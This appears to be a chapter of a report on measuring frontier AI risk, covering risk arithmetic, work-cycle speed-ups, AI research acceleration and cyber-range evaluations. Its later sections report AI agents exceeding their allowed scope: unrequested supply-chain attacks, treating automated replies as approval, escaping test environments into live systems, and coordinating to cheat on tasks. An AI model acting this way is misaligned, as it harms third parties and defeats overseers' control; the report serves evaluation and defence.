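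Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as a professional. If it does, 4% of attacks will succeed, and if it doesn't, 2% will, so the expected success rate is 2.6%. Evaluators then run a test that a professional-level model would pass 80% of the time and a weaker model 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it writes as well as a professional rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and the expected success rate rises to about 3.3%.

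Records of real attacks can refine the estimate in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it came from observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an expert's guess that 4% of attacks succeed might count as 50 attacks with two successes. If investigators then observe 200 attacks, four of them successful, the combined estimate is six successes in 250 attacks, or 2.4%.

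A network can also represent a shared cause. Suppose half of all attackers can complete each of two steps. If skill at one step is unrelated to skill at the other, a quarter of attackers can complete both. If the same attackers can complete each step, half can complete both. A node for the attacker's skill, with arrows to both steps, represents this dependence.

Such a network still depends on its builders' choices. For example, Murray and colleagues did not link the success rate to the number of attackers, although a more successful kind of attack would probably attract more criminals. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few critical thresholds, and they present their proposal as a direction for research.

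### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure such as $90 million is the product of four guesses rather than a measurement, and a company could adjust any of them until the total supported its plans. This objection is strongest where there is little history to check the guesses against. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and many victims don't disclose attacks. For an attack that nobody has attempted, the baseline is zero, so calculating an uplift ratio would mean dividing by zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the field as a whole lacks a stable scientific consensus.

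A capability threshold relies on the same guesses. When a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can automate attacks, it is assuming that enough people would use that ability, often enough and with enough success, to justify the cost. Because the company doesn't write these assumptions down, someone who disagrees with it can't tell whether the dispute is about the number of criminals or about how well businesses defend themselves.

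Written numbers are also easier to check. Murray and colleagues asked a security expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was one exercise with one expert, but nobody could run the same check on a claim that risk had risen "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual losses stay flat, its builders know something is wrong.

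The reply justifies writing the guesses down, but it doesn't make the total accurate. A rough total can still settle a decision if the best choice is the same across the plausible range. In the ransomware example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the success rate after release. It would prevent $45 million in damage on the central estimate and about $11 million on the lowest, so it is worth buying either way. If the safeguard cost $30 million, the decision would depend on the success rate, and the developer would have a good reason to pay for a trial to measure it.

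### Benefits and defence

The same methods can estimate benefits. Hong's trial could equally have been a study of trainee laboratory technicians. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group learned to grow cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. A college that trains technicians could estimate the total benefit by multiplying that gain by its number of students and the value of each trained technician.

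A charity could do a similar calculation with the donation experiment. If 10,000 people had conversations like those in the study, canvassers would raise about £660 more than no appeal, and the AI about £2,130 more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones. But the charity would have to find 10,000 people willing to talk to its chatbot, and some of them might give less to other charities afterwards. A scammer could use the same ability, and the money they raised would count as harm.

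Defenders also change the ransomware estimate. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their first risk models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Suppose companies use the new model to find and repair flaws, and the attackers' success rate falls from 4% to 1.5%. Yearly damage drops from $90 million to about $34 million, still more than the original $20 million because there are many more attacks. If the repairs take six months, damage in the first year is about $62 million. An evaluator could estimate the defenders' success in a trial that gives the model to some security teams and not to others.

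Their estimates also assume that every attacker has full access to the model's dangerous abilities. If the developer's safeguards stopped three-quarters of the $70 million increase in the example, damage would be $37.5 million. The reduction applies only to the increase, not to the whole $90 million, because the criminals caused $20 million in damage before they had the model.

Subtracting the harms from the benefits can hide who bears the harms. If better defences save large companies $100 million and ransomware costs small companies another $70 million, the net benefit of $30 million favours release, but the small companies would still have good reason to ask for help with their repairs before then.

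## Measuring which work cycles become shorter

In the ransomware example, a six-month wait for repairs nearly doubled the damage in the first year. How long work takes can therefore matter as much as whether a model can help with it.

A *work cycle* is a repeated sequence of steps in which the output of one round feeds the next. For example, a software team chooses a change, writes it, reviews it and releases it, then uses customers' complaints to choose the next change. A model that speeds up a single task, such as translating a contract, saves the same amount of time on each contract. When a model shortens a whole cycle, people can complete more rounds in a year, and the improvements compound. If a team improves its product by 2% in every round, the product is 29% better after a year of four-week rounds and 67% better after a year of two-week rounds.

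### From step times to cycle time

An evaluator starts by drawing the cycle and timing each step. She should count waiting as well as working, because a reviewer may need only half an hour to read a change but leave it in a queue for two days. Then she finds out which steps the model can do and how long they take with its help, including the time people spend checking its work. The new speed of the cycle is

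whole speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the original cycle time that the model affects and s is the speed-up of that share. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a model writes a team's code four times as fast.

| Step | Working days before | Working days with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a change | 1 | 1 |
| Write the code | 4 | 1 |
| Wait for a review and get it | 3 | 3 |
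| Test | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 7 |

Here p is 40% and s is 4, so the cycle runs 1.43 times as fast. Review is now the longest step. Even if the model wrote the code instantly, the cycle would still take six days, so the team would gain more from faster reviews than from even faster coding.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If the team starts writing four times as much code for the same reviewers, the review queue will grow and the cycle may take longer than ten days. An evaluator should therefore measure *throughput*, the number of changes the team finishes in a month, separately from *cycle time*, the time one change takes from start to finish.

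### More software changes, but slower ones

At one mid-sized software company, throughput and cycle time both rose. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave his engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

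To account for other reasons output might have risen, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when developers adopted the tools and kept rising as they used them more. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

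Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took 22% longer from first draft to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The company's overall cycle time also increased. Managers kept up by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

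Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, although this measure would miss faults that take a year to cause trouble. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

Human review may not decline everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. A few people who submit many changes probably account for most of the gap.

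In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured later stages of the work, closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

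| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If we use commits to measure the speed of writing code, s is 2.8, and the cycle formula then gives a p of about 36% for an overall speed-up of 1.3. The other 64% of the time went on work that AI had not made faster. This estimate is rough, partly because a release may now contain more than it used to.

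Demirer and colleagues describe the same pattern with an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. The cycle formula corresponds to 0.5, so software production seems to depend on its slow human steps even more than the formula implies.

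Customers may be another bottleneck. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to go through an app store.

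### The 52-fold speed-up

AI research is a cycle in which researchers choose an idea, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. This cycle gets special attention because it produces a better model, which can then help with the next round.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

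If part of a work cycle becomes 52 times faster (s = 52), the whole cycle becomes twice as fast only if that part originally took up at least about 51% of the cycle's time (p). With s = 3, p would have to be at least 75%. No speed-up can make a cycle twice as fast if it affects half of the cycle's time or less. If it affects 30% of the time, raising s from 3 to 52 only raises the speed-up of the whole cycle from 1.25 to 1.42.

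Even that calculation is generous, because 52 measures how much faster the code ran, whereas s should measure how much faster a step of real research was finished. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models.

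An incident at Anthropic gives a better idea of s for one kind of work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, so s was between 8 and 12 if a working day has eight hours. But Anthropic chose the incident as an example of success, and a fair average would include the times Claude sent an engineer in the wrong direction.

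Broader measures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 members of its research teams in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also found that human code review had become a bottleneck, as it had at He's software company.

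### Has AI doubled the rate of progress?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is a test of the whole cycle. To meet it, models would have to improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, for more than a few months.

The result is compatible with large gains for individual researchers. Making their work four times as fast would double the speed of the whole cycle only if that work had taken up at least two-thirds of it. Part of the cycle is also spent waiting for chips and running experiments on them. Ramez Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal data on real tasks, which also counts against a sudden acceleration.

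But a developer can't observe how fast progress would have been without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff numbers at leading laboratories have recently doubled or tripled each year. The extra chips and people could double the rate of progress without any help from AI. Progress could also stay on its old trend because AI was making up for research problems getting harder, and the developer might then wrongly conclude that AI had contributed nothing.

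### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI research might still accelerate after a slow start. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

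return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The estimate of the return to research compares two growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

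Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.59% improvement, which would lead to another 0.34%, and so on until the effect died away. But they also see evidence that the 9% has been rising.

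The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every stage of training counts. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the 15% requirement would fall to about 7%, low enough that the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold, the requirement is higher than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what laboratories spend on running models for research, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In a note from METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the paper call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

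An acceleration could also stop early. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as efficient. Progress might also be confined to problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. A developer's research cycle could then become much shorter while its models improved little at work that is harder to check.

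### The race between attack and repair

When somebody publishes a software flaw, two groups start work at the same time. Attackers try to turn the description into a working attack. Defenders have to write a repair, test it and install it on every machine that needs it. The machines are exposed for

repair time − attack time

if the attack comes first, and not at all if the repair does.

The British government's repair time fell from 50 days to eight. In a hypothetical case, attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, and a model cuts this to two.

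| Time to repair | Days exposed if an attack takes 20 days | Days exposed if an attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 30 | 48 |
| 8 days | 0 | 6 |

A tenfold faster attack lengthens the slow owner's exposure, which was already long, by 60%. The fast owner was safe before and is now exposed for six days. To be safe again, he would have to install repairs within two days, which may be impossible for a hospital that has to test each update on its equipment.

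A model can help both attackers and defenders and still leave the defenders worse off. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software and found more than ten thousand serious ones in the first weeks. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in defence had moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Attackers have nothing to repair, so the same model affects a larger share of their cycle. With s = 10, an attacker whose work is 90% analysis and programming goes 5.3 times as fast, while a defender whose work is 30% analysis and programming goes 1.4 times as fast.

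Records of real attacks distort attack times. The date of the first known attack is when somebody noticed one, so attackers may have been ready weeks earlier. An average over only the flaws that criminals exploited also leaves out those they tried and gave up on. Average repair times can mislead too. Even when the average is eight days, a tenth of the machines may go months without an update, and an attacker needs only one of them. An evaluator should ask how long it took to repair 90% or 99% of the machines.

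### Fewer rounds in the laboratory

Experimental biologists often work in a cycle: they design a molecule or a genome, build it, test what it does, and use the results for the next design. Suppose design takes one week, building four and testing three. A model that designs instantly shortens the cycle from eight weeks to seven, a speed-up of only 1.14 times, because a faster design doesn't make the cells grow faster.

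A model that makes better designs can reduce the number of rounds a project needs. If a project takes ten rounds of eight weeks, and design takes one week of each round, instant design cuts the total from 80 weeks to 70. If better designs mean that five rounds are enough, the project takes 40 weeks, even though each round is as long as before. An evaluator who timed only one round would miss nearly all of this benefit.

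In the experiment with viruses that kill bacteria, about one in 19 of the genomes researchers tested worked. To know how much time the models saved, an evaluator would need to know how often biologists succeed without the models and how many rounds they take. The evaluator would also need to count the specialists' time, since few laboratories can build and test hundreds of candidates at once.

### What can be measured before release

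A developer can estimate s before release with a trial that times people on the same step with and without the model. For the attack side of the security race, it can use a sealed test network to measure how long the model takes to produce working attacks on flaws published after its training ended.

Estimating p requires records of how long each step takes in a real organisation. The developer has such records for its own software and research, and a few customers could supply theirs. But the developer's staff know the model well and pay nothing for it, and much of their code is new, so a bank with thirty-year-old software should expect a smaller gain than they get.

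Some effects appear only after months of use. He and colleagues found a gain of about 12% when developers first adopted AI, but their month-by-month estimate reached a doubling after nine months. A short trial would have missed that increase. It would also have missed the queues, because reviewers can handle a week of extra work by staying late.

A developer could combine these measurements into a capability statement for a pilot. For example, it might claim that ten programmers who maintain a payroll service can use the model to cut the median time from an agreed change to its release from ten working days to seven. They would sustain this for six months with the same reviewers and without having to undo more of their changes. Equally capable teams using the best existing model would need at least nine days. The pilot would fail if the programmers wrote twice as much code but customers waited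 just as long for changes.

Six months is a long time to hold back a model, however, and three new frontier models came out during the last eight months of He's study. A developer will usually have to forecast a new model's effects from how people used the previous one and new measurements of the steps the new model does faster.

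## Finding which infrastructure is exposed

Whether a new model exposes a system depends on what the model can do, what the model or its user can reach, and how well the owner defends the system. For example, a company that takes 50 days to install a patch is in little danger if no attacker can reach the machine that needs it. Evaluators usually vary only the model and keep the starting access and defences fixed. This makes the models comparable, but the results apply only to systems with similar access and defences.

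Suppose a model inside an office network can take it over in 60% of attempts when no one is monitoring the network. A law firm whose staff often lose their passwords to phishing, and which has no one on duty at night, should be alarmed. A bank with a round-the-clock security team can conclude much less about its own risk from this result. A pumping station whose controls have no connection to any other network is not exposed to this attack unless an engineer connects them for remote maintenance.

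To find out what a release exposes, an evaluator lists the kinds of systems the model could affect and states what access an attacker would start with. She then tests the model on a cyber range and records how the range differs from real systems of that kind.

| Kind of system | Starting access to state | Where to test |
|---|---|---|
| Company networks | The public internet, an employee's password, or control of one machine | A simulated company |
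| Industrial control | The plant's office network, or the control network itself | A simulated plant |
| Software supply chains (shared code that other programs rely on) | An ordinary contributor's account | A simulated code-sharing site |
| Public services | The public website, or one citizen's login | A copy of the service with invented records |
| The developer's own systems | Whatever an agent has during training, testing or staff use | A copy of the test environment |

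The developer's own systems belong on the list because the model runs there first. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of its research.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

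The 32-step intrusion that Mythos Preview completed takes place on a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four connected sections. The attack runs from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers have planted the weaknesses that the model needs. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

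Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the figure of 6 in 10 for a newer version of the same model. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Two equally good models could easily differ by three successes over ten runs each, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better than the older one. But the newer version also finished a range that the older one had not.

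That range is Cooling Tower, the mock industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could interfere with industrial equipment. To test that, an evaluator would have to start the model past the office computers.

The token budget also limits what evaluators can conclude from a failure. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, reports that each doubling of the computing power a model uses during a run improves its performance by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no plateau. A criminal with more money than the evaluator could therefore get further with the same model.

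Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from June, suggests what defenders would change. Its agents completed a fair share of the attacks, but they often missed hidden ways in and failed long sequences, and their results varied from run to run. When the network had defences, they also left warning signs and set off *honeypots*, which are decoys meant to catch intruders. A security team that read its alerts could have caught some of them. GPT-6 Astra came out three months later, so these weaknesses may not apply to current models.

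### The arithmetic of a long attack

If an attack has n steps and the attacker has the same chance p of completing each one, the chance of completing them all is p^n. An attacker completes 32 steps about 19% of the time at 95% per step, and about 72% of the time at 99% per step. This four-point difference nearly quadruples the success rate of the whole attack, but it would hardly show in a test of single skills.

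The same calculation can estimate a model's success rate per step from the share of runs it finishes. Finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 to about 98.4%. These estimates assume that all steps are equally hard, but real steps are not. At 96.3% per step, a model would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Its failed runs got further than the formula predicts, probably because the hardest steps come late. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall may come from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to plan over a long task.

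The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, yet the newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, which corresponds to a success rate of about 84% per step.

The biggest difference from the simple formula is that an agent can retry a failed step. The table assumes 32 steps, an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and independent attempts.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance of completing the attack |
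|---|---|
| The attack ends | 0.08% |
| The agent may try each step up to three times | 77% |
| The agent may keep trying, but defenders catch it after one failure in ten | 45% |
| The agent may keep trying, but defenders catch it after half its failures | 2% |

On a cyber range without defenders, an agent can make many mistakes and still succeed. The same agent might almost never succeed against a company that notices half of its mistakes. Evaluators should therefore count failed and noisy actions as well as finished runs, since a defender could use those actions to stop the attack.

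Real attempts are not independent either. An agent that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail the same way every time, and one that finds another route may skip several steps. Defenders may also notice an attempt that succeeds.

### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones made sure that it had a route to the target. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, without deliberately including a route to the target. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to obtain the administrator's credential for the research network. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The NCSC found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

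Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

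A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the true rate is at least that high. However, all the runs used the same simulated machines with the same configuration mistake, so they are evidence about only one network.

The mistake, in a router, let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the company's outer machines first. The models still had no passwords, but AISI describes their starting position as "assumed compromise" in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has a connection inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to separately test attacks that start outside the network and inside it.

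Zero Energy was easier to attack than many real networks in some ways. Software monitored the machines for attacks, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. In other ways it may have been harder to attack, because it had no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a large organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

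Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. A median run of 15 hours would give a round-the-clock team a good chance to respond, but a five-hour run could start and finish overnight while nobody was on duty.

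AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that in a different test the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved and solved none in the top category. A model that beats one hardened target every time may therefore fail on another.

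The combined evidence supports only a narrow claim. GPT-6.2 Astra can usually take control of a small Windows network without cloud services on a budget of a few hundred dollars, if its cyber filters are off, it starts with a connection inside the network, and nobody responds to alerts. AISI did not measure how much the model would add to what a human attacker could do, so the claim has no baseline.

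### An attack that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI published results from a test that gave GPT-6 Astra security tasks in a simulation with its own internet. The test counted how often the model went outside its task to attack the simulated software supply chain. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No live systems were involved, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

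The 29.2% combines capability with propensity, since a model completes an unrequested attack only if it both tries and succeeds. Astra might have tried in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded, or tried in 90% and succeeded in about a third of those. A criminal would ask for the attack, so he would care only about how often an attempt works. A company using the model for honest work would care about the combined figure and about how many failed attempts it would have to clean up. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model cannot carry out the attack or that it never tries.

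Evaluators can measure capability by instructing the model to carry out the attack in the simulation and counting its successes. They can measure propensity separately by giving it an ordinary task and counting attempted attacks, successful or not. They can also change the instructions, which doesn't change the model's ability. AISI did this by stating that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets in the simulated internet.

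Astra often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply had probably come from a machine. A company that relies on its agents to ask before doing something risky would need to make sure a person answers.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. It may then have attacked more freely because it believed nobody could be hurt, or held back because it suspected a test. AISI considers it possible that Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation.

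OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, described the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions when browsing or doing office work. These findings can both be true because a model's behavior depends on the setting, and one that rarely damages a customer's files may still take reckless actions in a hacking exercise. The security company Socket objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, although the system card described them. A buyer who read only the announcement would have had no reason to restrict what the model could access.

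### What testers assumed and what happened

AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was wrong about what models could do. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during 2026, and that progress still exceeded them. But when models under test reached real systems that summer, the testers had mostly misjudged what the models could access.

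OpenAI had assumed that its test environment was isolated, until its agents reached Hugging Face's live systems in July. It had a warning weeks earlier when, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after the activity caused an outage. It closed those particular gaps and resumed training, but agents recreated the coordination channel within days.

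Anthropic had a similar problem. Later in July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations. A configuration mistake had left a testing environment run by another company connected to the open internet.

In the exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and expected them to download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents reached a real open-source project and real people. One agent submitted harmful code, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

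AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It had told the agents which networks they could attack and named several they could not, but OpenAI points out that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

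AISI's own findings might have changed its mind. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action in pursuit of the goal as cheating. An evaluator with that result could have assumed that some agents would misuse any access they had, and limited the access in advance.

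In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. The portal gave access to non-public files even though its purpose is to publish statistics, and a site like that would be easy to leave off a list of critical systems.

People have also used AI in attacks on public services. The Straits Times mentions recent cases involving the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such reports are weak evidence of what a model can do, because "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a translated email to a complete break-in, and the attackers might have succeeded without AI.

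Testers can check some of their assumptions about access with little effort. Before a run, an engineer can try to connect to outside systems from the test machine and look for shared services that several agents can write to. These checks would not find a route that depends on an unknown flaw, as the one in the Hugging Face case did, so testers also need someone watching the run who can stop it.

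### The same abilities in defenders' hands

After the July break-in, Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It chose GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models interfered with the work. A filter that limits what attackers can do with a model can also hinder a victim's response, unless the developer gives trusted defenders a version without the filter.

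Defenders can also search their own systems before anyone attacks. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform. Results from the Zero Energy range suggest that such searches could be valuable. The range's designers and reviewers had missed the error in the router, and the models found ways through the network for a few hundred dollars per run. A company could pay for the same kind of search and give the model passwords and network plans that an outsider would first have to steal. Models can also sort alerts and quarantine suspicious programs, according to advice from AISI and the NCSC summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices*.

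An owner can reduce exposure without AI by changing what an attacker can reach. Haigh advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, to fix flaws within hours on those that do, and to take offline old systems they cannot repair or monitor. A pumping station operator who cannot yet repair a faulty controller can usually disconnect it.

How long owners have to prepare depends partly on when others can download a model as capable as the closed one. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. If that gap held, a downloadable model that matches GPT-6 Astra at those tasks would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change, and the NCSC expects models that could solve Zero Energy to become downloadable during 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from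 a downloaded model, so an evaluator who relies on a developer's filters to keep a system safe should also estimate how exposed the system would be without them, and whether its owner could finish the repairs before such a model is available.

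## Finding which human roles the model can fill

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, GPT-6.1 Terra operates desktop software, and OpenAI's example of its work is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into an accounting program. Entering an invoice is a *task*, a piece of work with a definite result. An accounts clerk's *job* is all the tasks her employer pays her to do, which also include chasing missing invoices and answering suppliers. Her *role* is wider still, because it includes judgement, responsibility, and the power to refuse or report. She can notice that a supplier has no address, refuse to pay it, and tell the auditor that her manager approved the invoice. She may also be held responsible if she lets the invoice through.

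A model that enters every invoice correctly can do the task, but a data-entry test won't show whether it would stop a payment that shouldn't be made. Tests of ability also can't show who is responsible for a mistake, because employers and courts decide that.

### Employees and accomplices

A company that buys a model to do the clerk's tasks still needs someone to do the rest of her job, such as catching false invoices, and may not realize this until it has paid one.

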